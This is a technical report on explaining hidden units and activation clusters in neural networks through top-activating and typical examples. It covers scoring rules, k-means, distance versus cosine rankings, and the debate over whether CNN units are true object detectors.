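# Explaining hidden units and clusters by example: top-activating examples, typical examples and receptive-field crops

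## Hidden units, activation vectors and clusters

Explanation by example describes what an internal part of a neural network responds to. A researcher runs a large collection of inputs through the network, records one internal quantity for each, and puts the inputs with the highest values side by side. If the top nine photographs all contain a bicycle wheel, "bicycle wheel" is a reasonable first guess at what the quantity tracks. To describe a group of similar internal states, the researcher instead shows the inputs nearest to the middle of the group. Most of the research is on image classifiers, but people also apply the method to language models, using passages of text instead of pictures.

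### A small image network

Suppose a network sorts colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into three classes: car, bus and bicycle. Each photograph enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Three layers process these numbers, and a final step turns the result into one score per class. A *hidden unit* is any single quantity that the network computes between the photograph and the scores. Its value on a given input is its *activation*, which anyone with access to the network can measure.

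The three layers are convolutional, which means that each applies the same small sets of weights all over the image. A filter in the first layer is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Then it shifts the filter by two pixels and does the same again. For filter *c* at grid position (*i*, *j*):

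$$a_c(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_c+\sum_{k}\sum_{u,v} w_{c,k}(u,v)\,x_k(2i+u,\,2j+v)\Big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the *k*-th input grid, $w_{c,k}$ contains the filter's weights for that grid, and $b_c$ is the constant. With some padding at the borders, the result is a 32 × 32 grid of numbers. Since the weights are the same at every position, we can treat the whole grid as the output of one unit, called a *channel*. The grid is that channel's *feature map*. The toy network has 8 channels in its first layer. The second layer applies 16 filters of width 3 to those 8 feature maps and produces 16 maps of 16 × 16. The third applies 32 filters to the 16 maps and produces 32 maps of 8 × 8.

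For each photograph, the third layer holds a block of 8 × 8 × 32 numbers, 2,048 in all. The 64 values of channel 20 form its feature map, which shows where in the photograph that channel is active. The 32 values at one position, say the third row and fifth column, include one from each channel and form the *activation vector* at that position. Because of the way the layers connect, only a patch of 17 × 17 pixels, the *theoretical receptive field*, can affect these 32 values. The region that affects them noticeably, the *empirical receptive field*, is often smaller, and researchers have to measure it.

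### Clusters

Looking at single channels may be the wrong approach, because an object part such as a car wheel may correspond to a pattern across many channels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) started from this hypothesis in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*. They grouped similar activation vectors to find such patterns and called the groups "visual concepts".

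The usual tool for this is k-means. If 10,000 photographs go through the toy network, its third layer yields 640,000 activation vectors, each a point in a space of 32 dimensions. The researcher fixes a number of clusters, *K*, and picks *K* starting centres. Then:

1. Assign each vector to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.
3. Repeat until no vector changes its cluster.

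Four vectors with two channels each can illustrate k-means: (9, 1), (8, 2), (1, 7) and (2, 9). Suppose *K* is 2 and the starting centres are poorly chosen, at (9, 1) and (8, 2). In the first round, (9, 1) stays with its own centre, and the other three vectors join (8, 2), which is closer to them. The mean of those three is roughly (3.7, 6), so the second centre moves there. Now (8, 2) is much closer to the centre at (9, 1) and switches to that cluster. The new means are (8.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 8). Nothing changes in the next round, so the procedure stops with the two obvious groups, (9, 1) with (8, 2) and (1, 7) with (2, 9).

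Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres, so the procedure always converges. A bad choice of starting centres can lead to a poor grouping, so Wang and colleagues used k-means++, a variant that spreads them out. They also scaled every vector to length 1 beforehand. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so two patches count as similar when their channels are active in the same proportions, regardless of overall strength.

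Choosing *K* is difficult because k-means returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the data contain that many. Wang and colleagues began with as many clusters as the layer had channels and then merged some. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017) applied k-means to vectors of 512 numbers and typically needed about 200 clusters for each class of object. K-means also puts every vector in exactly one cluster, even those halfway between two.

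Researchers use "cluster of hidden units" in a second sense too. The toy network's data can be laid out as a table with 640,000 rows, one for each position in each photograph, and 32 columns, one for each channel. Wang and colleagues group the rows, while other researchers group the columns to find channels that behave alike across the dataset. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) did this in two ways, linking units either by the weights between them or by how well their activations correlate over a set of images. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and found that the units in the real groups more reliably shared an association with some feature of the input. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) runs k-means on the columns. It describes each channel by where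 it is active in every image, and groups channels that are often active in the same place.

One method can use both kinds of grouping. In *TreeView*, Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues (2016) first sorted the hidden neurons of a small network into groups with similar activations over the training set. They then clustered the training samples separately for each group of neurons, giving each sample one cluster label per group. In such a paper, "cluster" can refer to either step. In this report, a cluster is a group of similar activation vectors, and its *centre* is their mean, unless the text refers to a group of units.

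### From a number to a name

Hidden units need interpreting because nobody chose what they stand for. The toy network's designer decided that the second of its three final scores stands for "bus" and trained the network accordingly. Training adjusted the weights of channel 20 in whatever way improved those scores, so an activation of 7.3 in that channel has no unit of measurement and no predefined meaning.

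Reading a unit's weights helps only in the first layer. Each weight in a first-layer filter corresponds to a pixel value, so the filter can be displayed as a small picture. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) point out that this picture is also the pattern that excites the unit most among inputs of the same overall strength. The weights of channel 20 correspond instead to the 16 channels below it, whose meanings are also unknown. The number of weights is another difficulty. The toy network has about 12,500 parameters, while AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has 60 million, which *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) cites in explaining why large networks are hard to study.

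Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for interpreting the insides of networks, that a good test score, such as high accuracy on test images, does not establish that a network has learned an adequate solution. Test sets rarely cover everything a system will encounter in use, and a network can score well on them by picking up biases in the data.

Explanation by example gets from the number to a name in four steps:

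1. Rank the inputs. The researcher runs every image of a *probe dataset*, the collection that supplies the examples, and sorts the images by the activation of channel 20, usually by the highest value anywhere in its feature map. The images at the top are its *most-activating examples*. For a cluster, the researcher sorts activation vectors by their distance from the centre, and the nearest ones give the *most-typical examples*. *Exemplar* covers both.
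2. Choose the region to show. The highest value sits at one position of the 8 × 8 grid, and at most 17 × 17 pixels feed into it. The researcher can cut out that piece, the *crop*, or show the whole photograph with the region marked.
3. Look for what the exemplars share.
4. Give it a name, such as "spoked wheel", and treat the name as a hypothesis about inputs that nobody has looked at yet.

The researcher has to make a decision at each step. Erhan and colleagues raised most of these problems in 2009, when they asked how many samples to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each input is responsible for the high value. The choice of probe dataset also matters, because no ranking will turn up a bicycle wheel if the dataset contains no bicycles. Räuker and colleagues list this dependence on the diversity of the data as a limitation of all such methods.

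The third step also assumes that the unit responds to only one kind of thing. A *polysemantic unit* responds strongly to two or more unrelated things, such as wheels and printed text, and Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretations of such units are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. One response is to use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Researchers hope that a feature will respond to a single thing more often than a neuron does, and they use exemplars to explain features too.

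### The preferred stimulus

The procedure comes from neuroscience. A physiologist places an electrode next to a nerve cell and tries different stimuli to find the one that makes the cell fire most. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, thoroughly studied forty-five cells this way in anaesthetised cats, each for two to nine hours. One cell responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light, weakly to a small round spot, and not at all to a horizontal slit or a large spot. Hubel and Wiesel explained this pattern by a central strip where light excites the cell and flanks where light inhibits it. The vertical slit fills the strip and misses the flanks, whereas the large spot covers both, so the effects cancel. Hubel and Wiesel also brought the term "receptive field", meaning the area of the retina from which light can influence a cell,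 into the study of the cortex from Hartline's 1938 work on the retina.

They found the slit partly by luck. Haueis (2016), in *The life of the cortical column*, recounts how in 1958 they had been recording from one cell for hours when they slid in a glass slide with a black dot on it, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the thin shadow that the edge of the moving glass cast on the eye, not to the dot. The stimulus an experimenter means to show can differ from the one that drives the cell, and anyone who looks at a row of photographs can make the same mistake about what a unit responds to.

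A network is far easier to search than a cat's brain because a computer can run an entire dataset through it and record every unit exactly. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) showed the 48 test images that most strongly activated one unit, which were faces. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the display that became standard. For each of a random selection of channels in every layer above the first, it shows the patches that produced the nine strongest activations on the ImageNet validation images, arranged in a 3 × 3 block. The patches contained corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varied poses in the fifth. In the 2014 version, Zeiler and Fergus credit Girshick and colleagues with also showing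 strongly activating patches.

Next to each patch they printed a second picture, which highlighted the structures that had contributed to the activation. They made it by running the activation backwards through the network to the pixels. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the second pictures showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background. Even with both kinds of picture, it can be unclear what to name a channel. Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) teach from these images in *Neuron interpretation*, and they caption some fifth-layer blocks with questions: "Text? Dog torsos?" and "Faces or wheels?"

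An alternative to exemplars, which needs no dataset, is to synthesise an input that activates the unit strongly. Erhan and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem. Their method starts from random pixels, computes how the unit's activation changes with each pixel, adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats, while keeping the overall strength of the image fixed. The resulting image can contain patterns that appear in no photograph in the collection, and it can separate features that always occur together in photographs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a baseball, where real pictures make it hard to tell whether a unit depends on the shape, the colour or the stitching. Without extra constraints, the optimisation tends to produce noisy, high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a viewer, but constraints strong enough to make the image look natural can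 bring the misleading correlations back. Later work, such as *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, uses a second network that has learned to generate realistic images, and neuroscientists now do the same with living cells. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques to guide two image generators at once, partly because responses to photographs were so confusing. A single neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The two generators often produced images that looked quite different as wholes but shared a local detail, such as a curved edge. Exemplars, by contrast, are real inputs of a kind that the network may receive in use, and Räuker and colleagues cite evidence that they can be more useful than synthetic images when people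 have to predict what a unit will do.

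## Examples that activate a unit most

Take one unit and a probe dataset of *N* inputs, and let *s*(*x*) be a single number for how strongly the unit responds to input *x*. Sort the inputs from the highest score to the lowest:

$$s(x_{(1)}) \ge s(x_{(2)}) \ge \dots \ge s(x_{(N)})$$

The *top-k set* consists of the first *k* inputs in this order, $T_k=\{x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(k)}\}$. These are the unit's most-activating examples.

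The definition uses only the order of the scores, so every unit has a top nine, even a unit that contributes nothing to the network's answers. Nine photographs are also only 0.09% of the 10,000 in the dataset, and the display does not show whether the tenth scored almost as high as the ninth or far lower.

### From a feature map to one score

A channel produces a whole feature map for each image, so the researcher needs a rule that turns the map into one score. The usual candidates are the maximum and the mean over positions. For a map of height *H* and width *W*:

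$$s_{\max}(x)=\max_{i,j}\,a_c(i,j) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{mean}}(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}a_c(i,j)$$

The two rules can put the same photographs in opposite orders. Here are three possible maps with 7 × 7 = 49 positions:

| Feature map | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at one position, 0 elsewhere | 20 | 0.41 |
| 20 at five positions, 0 elsewhere | 20 | 2.04 |
| 2 everywhere | 2 | 2 |

The first photograph's maximum is ten times the third's, but its mean is only about a fifth as large. The channel would have to reach 20 at five positions for the first photograph's mean to be slightly higher. If the channel responds to wheels, ranking by the maximum will turn up a small, perfect wheel in the corner of a street scene. Ranking by the mean favours wheels that fill the frame, racks of bicycles, and any texture that activates the channel slightly all over. However, ranking by the maximum can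 also put a photograph at the top because of one odd patch, such as a watermark.

Zeiler and Fergus chose their blocks of nine by the strongest single activations. Recent work on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each, often ranks images by a unit's mean activation across patches instead. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes the mean as the typical choice, and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. One of the image encoders in the first paper produces 4,096 patch vectors per image. A feature with an activation of 20 on one patch and zero on the rest would have a mean of about 0.005, so ranking by the mean tends to miss images in which a feature responds strongly to something small.

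In text, a unit likewise takes a value at each word or piece of a word, so ranking inputs requires a rule for reducing those values to one number. Dravid and colleagues ranked functions of computer code by a neuron's mean activation over all the pieces in each function. Units that take only one value per input, such as those in the fully connected layers near the end of AlexNet, don't need a rule.

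### Filling the display

A small set of exemplars is more likely to look coherent than a large one. Suppose that 90% of the images that strongly activate a unit fit the name "lamp", and that each exemplar is an independent draw from them. The chance that all *k* exemplars fit is 0.9 to the power *k*, which is 59% for five exemplars and 12% for twenty. Dravid and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked GPT-5.4, a model that accepts images as well as text, whether a neuron's top images shared a single visual feature. They tried sets of 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 images. Fewer neurons passed as the set grew, although the rate began to level off at around 20, the number they adopted. A comparison between two groups of neurons changed little with set size, so the choice of *k* affects claims such as "half of these neurons have one meaning" more than claims about which group has more such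 neurons.

The researcher must also decide whether one image may supply several exemplars. If positions are ranked rather than images, one photograph of a bicycle rack can take up most of the display. Crops from neighbouring positions also overlap. In the toy network's third layer, the crops for two adjacent positions share 9 of their 17 columns of pixels. Researchers usually avoid this repetition by ranking whole images and taking one crop from each. *NeuronEye* (2026), which labels the features of a sparse autoencoder, also discards any feature that is active on fewer than a set number of distinct images.

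Taking only one crop per image does not remove near-duplicates. Photo collections often contain several shots of one scene or many copies of one product picture. Nine of these look coherent but amount to a single observation, so researchers have to remove near-duplicates first to get nine separate observations.

Showing images that do not activate a unit can help narrow down its name. Nine photographs of red sports cars fit "car", "red" and "shiny surface" equally well, but a red tomato with an activation of zero rules out "red". It makes more sense to draw these images at random from the lower half of the ranking, as Dravid and colleagues did for a test of their method, than to take the lowest-ranked ones. For many units, a large number of images tie for last place because the network replaces every negative result with zero.

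### Sixty images and a name

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used top-*k* sets to describe whole layers. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One had learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network had been given no object labels, and Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned to recognise objects anyway. They had reason to suspect it had, because when they removed parts of bedroom photographs until roughly the minimum needed for correct classification was left, the bed remained in 87% of cases.

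They ran about 200,000 images through both networks, roughly half of them centred on objects and half showing scenes. For each unit they took the 60 images with the highest activations and kept visible only the region that drove the unit, which they located with a measurement of its empirical receptive field. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at all 60 and did three things:

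1. They named the common theme in their own words. Zhou and colleagues offered no list of terms, since a list could have hidden properties that nobody had thought of.
2. They marked the images that did not fit the theme.
3. They assigned the theme to one of six levels of abstraction: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

Three additional images with strongly negative scores served as a check. Workers could not submit their answers until they had marked all three as not fitting.

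The *precision* of a unit is the percentage of its images that the worker accepted as fitting the name. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, or more than 45 of the 60 images. The comparison of levels included only these units.

This test is fairly generous, because the same person chooses a name to suit the pictures and then judges how well it fits. Broad names also make high precision easier to reach, since "animal" fits more pictures than "spaniel". The third task offsets this a little, because a unit that has high precision under the name "blue" goes in the lowest category.

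The two networks were similar in the early layers, where many units responded to simple elements and colours, but differed in the later ones. The scene network had more units for whole objects and scenes, while the network trained on object labels had more units for parts of objects. The last convolutional stage of each network has 256 channels. In the scene network, 15 of these responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, and each of the six lamp channels responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp. In the object network, 15 channels responded to dogs and several more to dogs' legs and bodies, which is unsurprising given how many animals ImageNet contains.

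Zhou and colleagues found a similar result in a second comparison, which involved no names. They ranked the images by the average activation of an entire layer and counted how many of the top 100 came from ImageNet. In an early layer, the counts were 55 for the object network and 47 for the scene network. In the last hidden layer, they were 78 and 24.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why the network had learned to detect these objects rather than others. The number of channels for an object correlated only moderately with how often it occurred in a collection of annotated scenes (0.54), but much more closely with how often it was the best clue to the type of scene (0.84). The scene network thus seems to have learned the objects that helped with its task. However, 115 of the 256 channels in the same stage did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also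 relied on textures or parts.

### Precision and missed instances

Suppose a worker judges that 54 of a unit's top 60 images contain lamps, which gives the unit a precision of 90%. If the dataset contains 2,000 images with lamps, those 54 are 2.7% of them. The precision would be the same whether the other 1,946 all ranked just below the cut-off or all had an activation of zero.

*Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of all lamps that score above a threshold. One unit might respond to every lamp, and another only to white, conical lampshades seen from the side. If the dataset contains at least 60 such lampshades, both units' top sets can consist entirely of lamps. A viewer will then label both units "lamp", which is roughly right for the first but badly wrong for the second.

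Even a perfect lamp detector would have a recall of only 3% here, because a set of 60 can include at most 60 of the 2,000 lamps. The unit's recall of 2.7% is therefore not evidence against it. Measuring its response to the other lamps requires looking at examples below the cut-off.

### The dispute over object detectors

A group of psychologists and computer scientists did that for AlexNet, first in Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, and at greater length in Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They recorded the activations of thousands of hidden units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. They also replaced the human judges with ImageNet's category labels, defining precision as the share of a unit's top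 60 images that belong to the most common category among them.

The main example is unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer. Of its top 60 images, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so it easily meets the 75% criterion for a butterfly detector. However, the dataset contains 1,241 Monarchs, and their activations span the unit's entire range. The unit's highest activation is 95, while the average for a Monarch is 39. For 72 of the Monarchs the activation is exactly zero, even though they look ordinary.

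Gale and colleagues put the unit through several other measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Monarchs among the top 60 images | 0.98 |
| Mean-activation selectivity | Average activation on Monarchs and on everything else | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity at the top-60 cut-off | Monarchs in the top 60 as a share of all Monarchs | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | Recall + specificity − 1, at the best threshold | 0.82 |

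Mean-activation selectivity comes from earlier work by Morcos and colleagues. The score is $(\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A})$, where $\mu_A$ is the unit's average activation on category $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its average on all other images. Units that are inactive on most images get high scores, because $\mu_{\neg A}$ is then close to zero and almost any category that activates the unit a little scores near 1. Gale and colleagues (2019) describe a unit that scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common category among its top images was orangutans.

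The sensitivity is only 0.05 because of the ceiling described above. Even a perfect detector's top sixty images could include at most 4.8% of the 1,241 butterflies, and this unit's top sixty include 4.75%.

Informedness is more useful because it takes the whole ranking into account. Specificity is the share of non-butterflies that fall below the threshold. A perfect detector has an informedness of 1 and a useless one has 0. Unit 1199 scores well, yet Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold are not Monarchs, so it would not work well as a butterfly detector in practice. Much of this is because Monarchs are rare, appearing in only about one image in 580. A unit that wrongly let through a tenth of the other images would admit some 72,000 of them, far more than the total number of Monarchs.

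Their strictest measure is the percentage of a category's images that activate the unit more than every image from other categories. The best hidden unit they found, also for Monarchs, scored 8%. A single stray image from another category can ruin this score, as they concede in the 2019 paper. AlexNet's output unit for goldfinches, which is trained to respond only to goldfinches, scored just 8.4% before the final step that converts scores into probabilities, even though almost all goldfinches activated it more than most other images did. A hidden unit's score of 8% is therefore weak evidence about whether it detects anything.

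Gale and colleagues also tested one channel from each of three later networks, two versions of GoogLeNet and one of VGG-16. Network Dissection, which compares where a channel is active with outlines of labelled objects, had rated each channel as the best bus detector in its network. On average, buses activated these channels more than other images did, but the activations overlapped a great deal. None of the channels reached a precision of 75%, and one had a precision of zero.

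Zhou and colleagues measured precision using Mechanical Turk workers' judgments, while Gale and colleagues used ImageNet labels. A worker can write "wheel" or "dog's head" under a set of images that spans dozens of ImageNet categories, and such a unit would get a high precision by the first method and a low one by the second. The 2019 paper reports average precisions of 10% to 15% in AlexNet's later hidden layers, over the top 100 images. Because the measures differ, this does not contradict the earlier finding that 60% of units pass 75%. ImageNet also assigns only one label per photograph, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" would count as an error.

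Zhou and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem of missed instances. They tested the named channels on 8,220 scenes in which people had outlined every object. For some channels they plotted precision against recall, which drops when a channel misses objects. They considered the results very good for many channels. Their six lamp channels also suggest why a single unit may have poor recall. If several units each respond to a different type of lamp, each will miss most of the lamps.

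Gale and colleagues admit that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable requires some activation threshold at which the unit gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. In their data, neither unit 1199 nor any other hidden unit in AlexNet comes close to meeting it. They accept that unit 1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. Its activation is zero on about 83% of all images but on only 6% of Monarchs, so it carries a good deal of information about butterflies. They also cite an experiment in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching category more than recognition of other categories.

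The 2014 paper's central comparison still holds. Two networks with the same architecture, judged by the same procedure, differed in what their units responded to most strongly, and the scene network had more units whose strongest responses fell on whole objects. The claim in the paper's title is no longer tenable, at least if a "detector" of lamps must find most lamps and ignore most other things. A top set with high precision supports only the weaker claim that the image usually contains a lamp when the unit is most active.

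### Models as viewers

The basic procedure has changed little since 2014, but a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, now often replaces the Mechanical Turk worker. Dravid and colleagues used one to study neurons that behave alike in independently trained networks. They generated 50,000 images, ranked them for each neuron, and gave GPT-5.4 a grid of the top 20, with a heat map next to each image showing where the neuron was active. The model had to decide whether one visual feature explained all 20 images and, if so, describe it. As network size increased, the share of neurons explained by a single feature rose among those that recur across networks and fell among the rest.

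The instructions were fairly lenient. They told the model that a neuron could pass even if the objects differed, as long as they all shared a texture or shape. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that such verdicts depend on the level of description. For example, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the viewer thinks of them as mammals, but two if the viewer thinks of them as separate species. The researchers therefore rely only on differences between groups of neurons.

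Unlike Zhou and colleagues' precision score, their method includes a test on images the viewer had not seen. After studying a neuron's top 20 images, GPT-5.4 received the next five in the ranking (21 to 25) and five random ones from the lower half, all without heat maps, and had to pick out those that would activate the neuron. It classified 79% of the images correctly, against 50% for guessing, and found 70% of the activating ones. This is decent evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but the test extends only slightly beyond the original set and leaves out the middle of the ranking, where most of the disputed butterflies were.

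Researchers name the features of sparse autoencoders in a similar way. Ferrando and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on the image encoders of two vision-language models and asked the models to explain each feature from its top five images. One feature was described as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", although it appeared to respond to the branches. *NeuronEye* uses an external model to write a short label for each feature, then groups features with similar labels. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) doesn't need a model to write labels, because its features respond to words as well as images. It ranks a vocabulary of 98,619 words alongside 80,000 images and names each feature after its top words. The top images for its "dog" feature include photographs, abstract logos and pictures of written text.

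In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) went back to counting instances outside the top set. They used bird photographs labelled with details such as throat colour, and looked for labels that recurred among a feature's top images. For feature 511, these images showed several species of gull, all grey above and white below. They then counted how often the feature was active for each species. It was active for 29 of 30 Western Gulls and for almost no buntings, warblers or hummingbirds, which fits the label "gull" well, but it was also active for 23 of 30 Mallards, which are ducks.

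For feature 3067, the top images shared a white throat and black eyes. The feature was active most often for the Ringed Kingfisher, in 18 of 30 photographs, and the rate was only 30% for the third species on the list. The top images for both features looked coherent. The difference was clear only from the counts: the other feature is active for most gulls, while feature 3067 is inactive in many photographs even of the Ringed Kingfisher. Chatzoudis and colleagues do not claim that their features are interpretable in general.

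## Examples nearest to a cluster's centre

To rank examples for a cluster, researchers need a measure of how well each activation vector represents it. Most use the distance from the centre μ, the mean of the cluster's vectors. The most-typical example is then the patch whose vector *x* has the smallest value of

$$d(x)=\lVert x-\mu\rVert$$

Two common alternatives are the dot product and the cosine. The dot product $x\cdot\mu$ multiplies the two vectors channel by channel and adds up the results. A unit does the same with its inputs and weights, so ranking by dot product is like using the centre as the weights of a new unit and finding the vectors that activate it most. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them.

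### Three rankings of the same vectors

Suppose that a cluster's centre is (2, 1). Here is how three activation vectors score:

| Vector | Distance from the centre | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.2) | 0.20 | 5.2 | 0.997 |
| (6, 3) | 4.47 | 15 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 3.16 | 10 | 0.894 |

Ranked by distance from the centre, nearest first, the examples are (2, 1.2), (5, 0), (6, 3). Ranking by dot product, highest first, reverses this order. Ranking by cosine similarity gives (6, 3), (2, 1.2), (5, 0).

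The vector (6, 3) is three times the centre, so it ranks first by cosine and dot product but last by distance. The vector (5, 0) is zero in the second channel, yet it has a higher dot product with the centre than (2, 1.2) because it is longer. If the first channel responds to round rims and the second to spokes, ranking by dot product can put a bold rim without spokes above an ordinary wheel.

The three rankings agree once the researcher has scaled every vector to length 1, as Wang and colleagues did. The squared distance is then

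$$\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert\mu\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot\mu=1+\lVert\mu\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot\mu$$

For a given centre, only the last term differs from vector to vector, so a smaller distance always means a larger dot product. After scaling, the three vectors in the table lie 1.241, 1.236 and 1.414 from the centre, so ranking them by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine. The cluster's most typical examples are then also the most-activating examples of a unit with weights μ and, like any top-*k* set, they leave out everything ranked lower.

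This equivalence holds only when vectors are compared against the same centre. Vectors of length 1 that point in different directions have a mean shorter than 1, so a loose cluster has a shorter centre than a tight one. If such a vector has a dot product of 0.5 with a centre of length 0.9, and of 0.4 with a centre of length 0.5, its squared distances from them are 0.81 and 0.45. K-means therefore assigns it to the second cluster, even though its dot product with the first centre is larger.

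Cosines also depend on where the origin is. In language models, activation vectors tend to share a large common component, which gives almost any two of them a high cosine. The vectors (103, 100) and (100, 103), for example, have a cosine of 0.9996. Subtracting the shared part, (100, 100), leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3), which have a cosine of 0. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) therefore subtracts an estimate of the common component from every vector before measuring angles.

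### How typical the nearest examples are

Few members of a high-dimensional Gaussian cluster lie near its centre. On a one-dimensional bell curve, by contrast, the values nearest the mean are the most common, and about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of it. In a round Gaussian cluster with a variance of 1 in each of 512 channels, a member's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 512 squared deviations that average 1 each, so it is about 512, and the distance is about √512 ≈ 22.6. The sum varies little relative to its size, so about 95% of members lie between 21.2 and 24.0 from the centre. Even the nearest of 10,000 members would typically be about 20 away.

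Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare this shape to a soap bubble. Density is highest at the centre, but there is so little volume nearby that it contains almost no members. The "most-typical" examples are therefore unusual, because their overall deviations are smaller than those of almost all other members. Leavitt and Morcos also retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A search for its optimal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. The average of many static images is also plain grey, so the centre of a cluster can look unlike all of its members.

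Real activation vectors don't form perfectly round clouds, because channels are correlated. A layer with 512 channels may vary along far fewer independent directions. With ten directions, 95% of members would lie between about 1.8 and 4.5 from the centre, and the nearest ones would be much less unusual than in a round 512-dimensional cloud. The strength of this effect in a given layer is hard to predict, so it is worth showing some randomly chosen members next to the nearest ones.

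The centre may also be a vector that the network never produces. If a k-means cluster consists of (10, 0) and (0, 10), its centre is (5, 5), even if no input produces a vector near that point. Rumbelow avoids this by building clusters around real activation vectors, called exemplars. Her method goes through a language model's activation vectors and adds each one to the region of the nearest exemplar if it is close enough. Otherwise, the vector becomes a new exemplar, which stays fixed. When she used moving averages instead of fixed exemplars, some regions often drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data.

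She still stored each region's mean, which let her compare it with the exemplar as a concept detector. The test used 500 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that provides texts with and without each concept. For each concept, she picked the region that best separated 144 labelled texts, then tried it on 72 others. Each text's score was the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens (words or pieces of words) and the exemplar or mean being tested. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the means averaged 0.937 and the exemplars 0.832. The means also did better at the four other cluster sizes she tried, although the gap shrank to 0.016 for the smallest clusters.

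A real example has the advantage over a mean that a viewer can read it, but this comparison suggests that a single example can summarise the cluster noticeably worse than the mean does. Rumbelow's exemplar is whichever vector arrived first, so the vector nearest the mean would probably have done better.

### Choosing examples as a set

The nearest examples may each be a good representative and still make a poor set, because they can all show the same thing. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, define three criteria for choosing *M* examples, using vectors of length 1:

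- A typical set contains the *M* examples with the highest average similarity to all members. The average of $x\cdot y$ over all members *y* is just $x\cdot\mu$, so this is the ranking by distance to the centre again.
- A jointly representative set leaves every member close to at least one chosen example. It maximises $\sum_i \max_{j\in S} x_i\cdot x_j$, where *S* is the chosen set.
- A diverse set maximises the total distance between the chosen examples.

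A cluster might contain nine photographs of a wheel, taken at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80 degrees from the side view, whose similarity falls evenly with the difference in angle. The typical set of three is 30, 40 and 50. The jointly representative set is 10, 40 and 70. A diverse set consists of 0, 80 and any third photograph, since its distances to the other two always add up to 80. A viewer who sees only the typical set will probably conclude that the cluster is about wheels seen at an angle.

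Qiu and colleagues asked 24 adults to choose examples for teaching someone about an invented species of alien. Each of the three species varied smoothly between two extreme forms. When participants could pick only one example, they most often chose the midpoint, in 26% of trials. With two, they most often chose both extremes, and with three, both extremes and the midpoint. When they chose more than one example, joint representativeness, alone or combined with diversity, predicted their choices best, and typicality predicted them worst.

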